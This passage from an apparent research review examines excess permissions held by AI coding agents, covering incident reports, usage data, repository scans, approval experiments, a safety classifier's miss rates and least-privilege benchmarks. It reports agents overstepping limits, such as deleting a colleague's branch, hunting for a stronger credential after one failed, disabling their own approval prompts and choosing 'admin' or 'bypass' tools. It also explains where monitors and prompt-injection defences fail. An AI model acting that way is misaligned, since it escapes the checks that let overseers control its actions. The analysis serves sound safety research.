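For Anthropic's branches, the answer depends on what the user meant by "clean up old branches", which could reasonably refer to copies on the user's own machine or to those on the shared server. Limiting the agent's access to local branches would have prevented the deletion. The agent could still have cleaned up the local copies, but it would have had to ask the user for more access if they meant the shared ones. Asking would have been a minor interruption compared with deleting a colleague's work.

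The agent needed permission to assign roles to fulfill the request for billing access, but anyone who can assign any role has the authority of an administrator. An administrator could have restricted the tool's arguments so that the agent could assign only roles from a short list, including the read-only billing role. This would have prevented the error without blocking the task. Removing the tool would also have prevented the error, but the agent couldn't have completed the task.

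These answers all benefit from hindsight, some more than others. Keeping development work away from production data is an old rule that a company can apply without foreseeing what an agent will do. It would have been much harder to anticipate that a request for billing access needed a list of permitted roles.

The test also assumes that the agent would have stopped when it met the limit. The PocketOS incident began when a credential failed, which in practice worked like a refusal, and the agent responded by finding a more powerful one. Removing a permission from the agent's own credential achieves little if the agent can reach another credential with the same permission, so its effective permissions include those of every token it can read.

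### What case reports can't show

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. Railway's admission, for instance, shows that a token created for managing domains could delete a production database. But such cases can't show how often these failures happen, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which agents held similar permissions. The same few incidents could come from thousands of such sessions or from many millions. Case reports also don't compare agents with people, who delete production databases by mistake too.

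Incident reports also don't show how often broad permissions were useful. If an agent finds a spare credential and uses it to complete the work correctly, the developer has no reason to write about it. Anyone estimating the drawbacks of narrower permissions would need to count these sessions too, and would probably find some in which the user was happy with the result.

The people who describe an incident usually have a stake in how it is explained. Crane was an angry customer who had contacted lawyers, and he wrote before he knew that his data was recoverable. Railway's reply promotes its own tools for agents. Anthropic's examples appear in posts that recommend the feature designed to prevent such incidents. The most useful statements are therefore those that go against the speaker's interest, such as Masad's admission about the production database and Railway's admission about how it presented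 its tokens.

Public collections of cases have the same problems. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues reported harms from AI systems, bases its PocketOS entry on three reports and its Replit entry on five. The number of reports mostly reflects press interest. News coverage of the Replit case drew heavily on the same posts by Lemkin and Masad, so five articles aren't five independent observations.

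Dramatic failures, such as a wiped company database, are more likely to attract that coverage than minor ones, such as a deleted branch that a colleague restores ten minutes later. Anthropic's log includes minor events, but the company has published only selected examples, without a total or the number of sessions the log covers.

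## Field measurements and surveys: what permissions people give agents

Usage data, scans of published files and surveys give some idea of how many agents have the kind of access that let agents do damage at Replit and PocketOS. Anthropic's usage data is the most direct, because the company can observe what people do in Claude Code without asking them. But it has published only percentages, and most of them appear in a post that argues for replacing manual approval with auto mode.

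### Approvals and allow rules in Claude Code

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's engineering account of the feature reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic put the figure at 97% in an August post, but the two percentages have different denominators. The August post also describes the rules users had written for themselves by June.

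| Figure | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 93%, then 97% | Approvals | Permission prompts |
| 49.5% | People who wrote a shell allow rule by hand | Active command-line users |
| 5% | People whose rules allow any shell command | Unclear |
| 43% | People whose rules allow a whole interpreter, such as Python | Unclear |
| 62% | People who had ever turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users, not defined further |
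| 25% | Sessions that started with prompts off | Interactive sessions |

Because the approval rates are shares of prompts, a developer who answers 200 prompts counts a hundred times as much as one who answers two. The rejection rate fell from 7% to 3% between Anthropic's two accounts, which doesn't necessarily mean users became less careful. The company doesn't say which weeks or users each figure covers, and some people moved to auto mode in between, so their answers dropped out of the count. New allow rules should have pushed the approval rate down, since they remove prompts that users nearly always accept.

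A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands out of habit, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they think it is unsafe. Anthropic's experiment in which paid testers saw a clearly dangerous command is a better test of attention.

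The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had a very broad rule and only 1.5% had written nothing but narrower ones. That is possible, because a single rule for Python puts a user in the 43%, even if they also have thirty narrow rules. In the second case, the users with a very broad rule are 48% of the 49.5% who had written any rule, or about 24% of active users.

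Anthropic adds that the share, apparently the 49.5%, was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, every user would have a rule within a year, so the growth would have to slow.

The last two figures are harder to interpret. The 62% combines people who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test` with people who routinely turn off every prompt. The 25% counts sessions, so a small group who start many short sessions could account for much of it. Anthropic recommends running those sessions in a container or virtual machine but doesn't report how many were. Turning off prompts in a disposable machine that holds no credentials gives the agent little excess authority.

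### Why permission to run an interpreter covers almost everything

A rule that allows `python` with any arguments restricts only the first word of the command, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. The agent can write a program and run it without a permission prompt, and that program can read the developer's files (even those covered by deny rules), start other programs and connect to the network. Anthropic calls interpreter rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command.

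Membership of the `docker` group causes the same problem in conventional systems, but it can turn an ordinary account into root. An interpreter rule leaves the agent with the developer's account and removes the user's chance to refuse. The rule is therefore equivalent to admin access within Claude Code's permission system, but not on the machine as a whole. A sandbox would still limit what the program can reach, except when the agent reruns a command outside it.

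Other programs besides interpreters work this way. Anthropic warns in its documentation about tools such as `npx` and `docker exec`, which run whatever command comes after their name. It also notes that `git` has an option to run another program, so allowing every `git` command allows much more than version control. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 43% includes rules like these. If the figure excludes them, the true share of users with very broad rules is higher.

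In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow any shell command, a whole interpreter or a package manager's run commands, so the classifier reviews those commands. The broad rules remain in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic says that narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in effect, even though the command such a rule allows can run code the agent has just written, as the earlier example showed. Because auto mode became the default for many users in August, the June figures probably overstate how often broad rules now take effect.

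### Permissions in public repositories

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) looked for broad permissions in published configuration files. They use "harness" to mean these files, not the software that enforces the rules in them.

The study started with 9,295 candidate repositories on GitHub, found through topic labels, README files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. Removing duplicates and repositories with little or no agent configuration left 3,171. Of these, 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills, hooks and MCP servers. A scanner then checked the files against fixed definitions.

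| Finding | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 with hooks or settings |
| Broad tool permission in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 with skills |
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of 1,063 with MCP configuration |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% | Not applicable |

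The first row covers shells, interpreters, package runners and a few utilities that can start other programs. Its smaller denominator still includes setups that have hooks but no allow rules, so the rate among people who publish allow rules is at least 12.6%. Skill permissions last for less time, because Claude Code applies them while the skill is in use and clears them at the next user message.

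The MCP finding concerns which program runs, not how much access it has. If a setup names a package without a version, a later installation may fetch different code, so a user who approved the server in May could be running a program in June that nobody on the team has examined.

A second program checked the scanner's results, a language model judged the disputed cases, and one author reviewed the labels by hand. The author agreed with 93.3% of the labels overall but only 70.7% of the disputed ones. Agreement on the disputed cases, corrected for chance, was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These disputes don't affect the count of 67 setups, because the second program reproduced every finding behind it.

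That agreement doesn't prove the definitions were right, and one of them was wrong. Both programs had counted rules that allow every use of `find`, a file-searching tool that can also run other programs. In Manual mode, Claude Code still asks before `find` runs another program, even when such a rule exists. Kapner and colleagues discovered this in Anthropic's documentation and removed 62 findings.

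The 2.5% is far below Anthropic's figures, but the scan missed most of the rules Anthropic counted. Claude Code saves "don't ask again" rules in a local settings file that developers don't usually publish, and personal settings stay in the developer's home folder. A published rule, however, can spread to everyone who downloads the project and accepts its settings.

The sample favours people who advertise their setups, and Kapner and colleagues didn't weight repositories by how many people use them. They also didn't run the agents or check unflagged repositories for missed problems. The results show what some people publish, but not how often a broad rule takes effect or leads to harm.

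### File access beyond a tool's description

When a user approves an MCP tool, the description may mention one project folder while the server behind it can open almost any file in the account. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for tools that let an attacker exploit this difference.

Suppose an attacker can influence the arguments that an agent passes to a tool, for example through text on a web page. The tool has the flaw if the attacker can use those arguments to cause any file read or write that the tool's description and setup don't justify. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, because the server uses the developer's authority on a file the attacker chose.

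Huang and colleagues collected 21,097 listings from nine registries. They selected 7,222 open-source servers that were meant to run locally and were able to classify the tools of 4,806. A language model labelled each server's purpose and whether its tools handled files. By these labels, 787 of the 4,806 servers (16.4%) handled files even though file access wasn't among their purposes.

Those 787 are only possible violations, since a server that remembers notes between sessions, for instance, has to save them somewhere. Huang and colleagues call the number a screening signal and didn't measure the accuracy of the labels behind it. They did test two later classifiers, each on about 300 examples they had labelled by hand. Of the positive results, 99.5% were correct for the classifier that looked for tools that reached beyond their stated purpose, and 95.3% for the one that looked for path checks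 an attacker could get around.

For stronger evidence, they ran selected tools and placed a fake credential outside the folders each tool should need. A case counted as confirmed if it passed three checks:

- Without a sandbox, the tool disclosed the credential or had another effect it shouldn't have had.
- With a sandbox limited to the expected folders, an ordinary request still worked.
- With the same sandbox, the harmful request failed.

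The team confirmed 150 cases. In 136, the fake credential appeared in the tool's response. For the other 14, they relied on other evidence, such as a file the tool had written. The team also reported 13 findings to maintainers, including two in Anthropic's Git server that have CVE numbers, although another researcher had reported one of those two first.

Dividing 150 by 4,806 wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the 150 cases are tools, the 4,806 are servers, and the team tested only promising candidates. A language model also drafted the boundary B(t) for each tool, and nobody measured how often it got the boundary right. If a boundary was too narrow, the test could have counted legitimate access as a flaw.

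The scanned servers may not be typical of those people install. Of the servers that started, 84% came from one registry, and nearly all were written in Python or for Node. The scan also doesn't include installation counts. Still, it found a kind of excess authority that users may not know they have granted. Almost any local server without a sandbox has access it doesn't need, and the 150 cases show that outsiders could use some of it.

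### What companies report about their own agents

Surveys cover more kinds of agents than Claude Code data does, but they rely on what respondents know and choose to report. 1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data that no one had approved them to access. Of the developers surveyed, 40% gave agents access that remained after the task ended.

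A third of surveyed developers who use agents said their company had had a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with excess permissions. These accounts include ordinary service accounts, so some of the incidents may not have involved agents. The survey also found that agents touched roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved, but few respondents probably have the records to measure this. One respondent quoted in the article described their company's audit trails for non-human accounts as "basically nonexistent".

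The other survey questioned 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Three in four reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign, and about a quarter said an agent had seen data it shouldn't have. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* presents these results with comments from an executive at Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems and presumably commissioned the survey.

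While 84% of respondents claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Many therefore couldn't have checked whether an agent had exceeded its permissions, so they may have missed some incidents, and some of those they reported may have had other causes.

Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other option. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara explains that companies find it hard to decide what a new agent needs and don't want to disrupt useful work, so they plan to restrict it later but rarely do. His explanation fits both the difficulty of estimating the permissions a task needs (N(t)) and the gradual build-up of access that NSA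 and CISA found in ordinary accounts.

Both companies sell products for the problem their survey describes, and the articles don't give the response rates or the full questions. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many security staff believe their agents have too much access, but much weaker evidence of how much access those agents have.

### A baseline from cloud programs

Before coding agents existed, people also gave software more permissions than it needed. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) measured this in applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs called functions on Amazon's computers. Each function has a role that determines which cloud resources it can use.

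The study covered 789 open-source applications with 1,293 functions. Its tool read each function's source code, identified the calls to cloud services and looked up the permissions those calls required. It then subtracted these from the permissions the developer had granted. This is the same calculation as G \ N(t), except that it uses a function's needs instead of a task's.

One task-management application had five functions that shared six database permissions, though each function needed only one of them. The function that listed tasks, for example, could also delete them.

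The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Yeboah-Duako and Datta also report averages, but these are less useful because a single wildcard can stand for hundreds of permissions. The averages are about 419 granted and 1.55 needed in their introduction, but 683 and 2.40 in their results section. The lower pair may be per function instead of per application, since it is close to the per-function averages their totals would give.

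The study found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications and permissions closely matching their needs in only 26.1%, which leaves about a quarter unaccounted for. The tool may also have undercounted the excess, because it kept some permissions that the code didn't clearly require if they fitted the function's other activity.

The more serious excess permissions resemble those people give agents. Ten applications could perform every action on every AWS service, much like an agent that can run any shell command. About 163 more could perform every action on at least one service, such as file storage. Almost a fifth of all the applications had an unnecessary permission that could help a function gain more access, although the study identified these permissions by keyword and may have misclassified some.

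The study shows that developers grant broad permissions to ordinary programs too, but its figures can't be fairly compared with those for agents. A function's code determines which permissions it needs, so its developer could have avoided granting most of the excess. But a coding agent has some of its excess permissions because its next task isn't known in advance.

Nine cloud permissions also can't be compared with nine allow rules, because the units differ. A cloud permission usually covers one action, such as reading a record, whereas one rule for Python covers almost everything the developer's account can do. The cloud permission also gives the function access it would otherwise lack, while the allow rule lets an agent use access it already has without a prompt.

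Human accounts would make a closer baseline, because a developer's needs also change from task to task. Logs can show which permissions a person used, but an unused permission may still be necessary. An administrator may need access to a backup system only once a year, when something fails. A fair comparison would give developers and agents the same tasks, then record which permissions each held, used and needed.

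## Controlled tests of human and automated approval

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment on whether people who approve nearly every permission prompt would notice a dangerous one, which usage data can't show. The experiment compared people's answers with those of auto mode's classifier.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

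The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. By subtraction, both blocked 137, and neither blocked the rest.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

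Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. This overlap may have occurred because some commands looked less dangerous to both the testers and the classifier.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. If the timing wasn't random, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to see the command late, so fatigue, the obvious explanation, may not account for the whole drop.

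The sample is large, so the setting is a bigger concern than chance. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. They may have reasonably assumed that the test environment was disposable. This probably made them less careful than developers at work, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Their experience is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers".

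The results also measure only how often dangerous commands were blocked, so an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary commands the testers or the classifier blocked in these sessions, or how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% depends heavily on which ones they were. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in a post promoting it.

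People did better in a smaller randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions by hand let through 96 of 238 actions that exceeded the task (40.3%). The total is consistent with 34 people each seeing seven such actions. The gap between the experiments may arise because a single dangerous command is easier to miss among dozens of harmless ones, but the experiments also used different actions, so the cause is uncertain.

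Other participants in that experiment wrote permission rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions by hand. The rule-writing group had only 16 members, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) was about 10 to 40 points.

Warning people about security risks may not make them much more careful when approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that awareness of security incidents was not associated with more careful approval. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

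Even an attentive user may lack the information needed to judge an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and identified uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of them. These prompts showed commands but not their effects on files. OpenAI says users approve commands they don't fully understand because of lack of expertise and fatigue.

### How the classifier decides

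According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules before it consults the classifier. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, with some exceptions. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools. Changes to Claude Code's own settings also go to the classifier, even if an allow rule covers them. This addresses the kind of flaw that let Copilot's agent turn off its own approval prompts.

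Auto mode applies allow rules before it runs the classifier, so it has to suspend the very broad ones. Otherwise, some of the most dangerous actions would skip the classifier. Anthropic admits that any list of these broad rules will be incomplete.

The classifier first runs a fast filter that answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same information again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so this slower second stage runs only occasionally.

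The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the actions the agent has requested. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain a prompt injection. Without this material, the classifier can't always check where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job the agent wants to cancel. But when Anthropic included the material, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages instead, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

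Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier therefore roughly estimates whether each action falls within the user's task. This resembles the estimate of N(t) that a per-task grant requires, but it is based on what the user asked for, which may differ from what the task needs.

### Error rates and a sample of 52

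In March 2026, Anthropic reported the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so current error rates may be different.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
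| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions would have 0.8 false alarms on average. A false alarm does little harm because the agent can usually find another way to continue. A missed dangerous action can do much more harm, and the rate of such misses was estimated from the smallest sample.

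The nearest whole number to 17% of 52 is 9. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, uses x = 9 missed actions, n = 52 actions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²) = (9 + 1.92) / (52 + 3.84) ≈ 0.1956

margin = z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²) = 1.96 × √(7.44 + 0.96) / 55.84 ≈ 0.1017

The interval for the classifier's miss rate runs from about 9.4% to 29.7%. The result is therefore compatible with a classifier that misses anywhere from about one dangerous action in eleven to about three in ten. With a sample of 520 actions and the same share of misses, the interval would have been about 14.3% to 20.8%.

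This calculation assumes each action counted once. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic chose the actions. Each action was either refused by an employee during a session or flagged later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used its test set of overeager actions to tune the first stage. If this was the same set of 52, the published rates may be somewhat better than the classifier's rates on new cases.

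In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request may not mean to let it overwrite the history of a shared branch. The agent and the classifier can make the same mistake when interpreting a vague request.

Anthropic calls replacing careful manual approval with auto mode "arguably a regression" and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The 89% in the tester study is consistent with this, because most of those testers weren't reviewing carefully.

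### Tests by outside organisations

Anthropic also asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. The improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the original had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

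A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With permission prompts turned off and no classifier, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, the test provides little evidence about how much protection the classifier adds.

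The same test included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with automated review and 19.03% with full access. Full access also removes the sandbox, so automated review may not account for all of the difference. The browser tools in this test lacked the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode failed to block 81.0% of unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), a rate they do not consider directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

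### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Both scales ran from 0 to 10. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

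This comparison is observational, because Anthropic didn't assign sessions to a mode at random. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so users had generally chosen it themselves. They may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual approval for risky work on production systems. Either difference could produce a gap even if the two modes were equally safe.

The share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm also depends on how many harmless sessions Anthropic's systems flagged. Suppose people ran 1,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each mode caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6/95 = 6.3% and 6/250 = 2.4%. These match Anthropic's percentages, although the modes in the example are equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in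 each mode, so readers can't rule out this explanation.

Without the missing counts, readers also can't calculate a confidence interval. Anthropic doesn't say whether the grading model knew which mode each session had used, or how often people agreed with its grades. The result fits the tester study but is weaker evidence that auto mode itself reduces harm.

### Whether approval enforces least privilege

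Reviewing each action arguably enforces least privilege, because an approver can decide on each action as it arises, without a list of permissions drawn up beforehand. The classifier's rule that unrequested actions are unauthorised is a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. An approver can also stop an agent from misusing a permission that its task requires, which a fixed grant can't do.

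The opposing view is that approval leaves the agent's permissions unchanged and only filters how the agent uses them. Anthropic's documentation similarly distinguishes permission modes, which control whether Claude asks before an action, from sandboxes and other isolation, which determine what the action can reach once it runs.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, in which the code behind the command was harmful in one task and harmless in the other. Approvers that judged only text struggled to tell the harmful tasks from the harmless ones. One of these approvers was Anthropic's auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with other companies' models, so its results don't describe Anthropic's own setup.

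Wu and colleagues' system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the approver what changed. It blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without seeing these changes, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. The system can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, so it depends on a sandbox that prevents them.

A user's instructions to the classifier have a similar weakness, because they can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space. If a user tells Claude not to push code, the classifier blocks attempts to do so, but it rereads that instruction from the conversation each time. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

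Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

The filtering view describes Claude Code without a sandbox more accurately, because approval can reduce how often an agent uses excess authority but doesn't remove it. Approval comes closer to enforcing least privilege in Codex, where the reviewer considers requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI calls this automated review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on doesn't widen the sandbox. If the reviewer refuses a command, the sandbox's limits still apply, but a command wrongly allowed to run outside the sandbox can use whatever the developer's account can reach.

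## Benchmarks: whether models choose the permissions a task needs

A permission prompt or a classifier has less to catch when the model asks for little authority. In 2026, several research groups tested whether models list only the permissions a task needs, choose the weaker of two tools that both do the job, and leave alone whatever the user didn't ask them to touch. The groups mostly used invented tasks, because measuring excess authority requires knowing what a task needs, and real sessions don't include that information.

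### Stating the permissions in advance

The model that will do a task could also estimate N(t), the set of permissions the task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, which tests how well models do this on 120 realistic terminal tasks. For each task, the model receives the instruction and the terminal environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

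In early 2026, frontier models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task required and also granted access that the task never used or that exposed sensitive files. For example, a policy for fixing a test might omit the folder where the test runner writes its output but include a file of passwords. Making such a model more cautious would remove the passwords but probably break more tasks, while making it more generous would probably break fewer tasks but expose more sensitive files.

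Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. Each model became more consistent in its own kind of error, so some kept granting too much and others too little. Yan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from writing the policy in one go, because the model has to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one at the same time.

They therefore split the choice of permissions into two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether the task justifies each entry and how sensitive the file is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it made attacks less successful on every model tested.

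Even a perfect score on AuthBench would leave room for misuse, because its policies control access to whole files and can't limit what the agent writes in them. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues aim for finer grants, such as permission to transfer $100 to Bob once instead of permission to make transfers.

An agent also has to estimate permissions when it hands part of a job to another agent. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training a model to grant narrower permissions when it does this, and details one case. The main agent had to decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal documents justified a reported change to a boundary. Before training, it gave the image-analysis agent the whole image folder and tools to read and search it. After training, it gave that agent only two images, one file of descriptive data and the reading tool. It also gave the agent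 handling the legal question one document instead of a whole folder.

The trained model completed all five rounds of the task and the original completed four, so the narrower grants didn't keep the trained model from finishing. This is a single case that the paper presents as representative. The task is also easier than debugging, because the main agent could identify the relevant documents before any agent opened them.

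### Choosing the weaker of two sufficient tools

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested a narrower ability with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios contains a user's request and six simulated tools, any one of which can complete the request. Three of the tools have lower privilege and three have higher. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent can submit the enrolment through the adviser's system or use an administrator's tool that forces the entry and skips the usual checks.

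Let U be the set of tools that could complete the task and that the agent hasn't ruled out, and let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t. Choosing a tool h is over-privileged if U contains some tool l with p(l) < p(h). By this definition, a choice can be over-privileged even when it does no harm and produces the right result.

The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a brief service outage, and a second call succeeds. The more powerful tools always work on the first call. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a more powerful tool before trying all three weaker ones.

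| Model | Released | Over-privileged, all scenarios | Over-privileged, coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2026 | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 37.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2025 | 31.8% | 25.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 21.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 17.5% | 16.4% |
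| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 8.6% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 2.6% | 6.0% |

The overall figures for MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5 are calculated from the paper's results for each field of work. The two smallest models did worst, but size and age don't explain all the differences between models, since MiniMax-M2.7 is among the newest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an over-privileged choice in only 14 scenarios. Eight of those were in coding or infrastructure, although these fields make up less than a quarter of the benchmark.

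Agents became more likely to switch to a powerful tool as errors accumulated. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These counts understate the increase because scenarios drop out once the agent escalates. At most 539 scenarios remained after the first choice and at most 526 after the second, so the escalation rate rose from 0.9% to at least 2.4% and then to at least 6.7%.

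The agent at PocketOS did something similar when a credential failed and it looked for another. But the agent in the benchmark had a much easier option, because calling the same tool again would have worked.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied one such method, AgentAlign, to two small models from 2024. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Using an administrator's tool to enrol a student isn't harmful in the way this training targets, so little in the training would steer a model away from it.

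Newer models may still have this problem. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, cite FORTIS, a related benchmark that found substantial over-privilege in the skills and tools chosen by the ten models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both from 2026).

ToolPrivBench can't show how often a coding agent would make such a choice in real use. A language model wrote the scenarios, two other models and human reviewers judged from the tools' descriptions whether each tool was sufficient, and nobody ran a real tool. Many of the powerful tools have names containing words such as "admin", "force" or "bypass", which may make their risk more obvious than that of real tools. But the powerful tools never fail, so escalating is more rewarding than it would often be in practice. Coding agents also seldom choose among six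 equivalent tools. They usually have a shell, and the privileges they use depend on the commands they write.

### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

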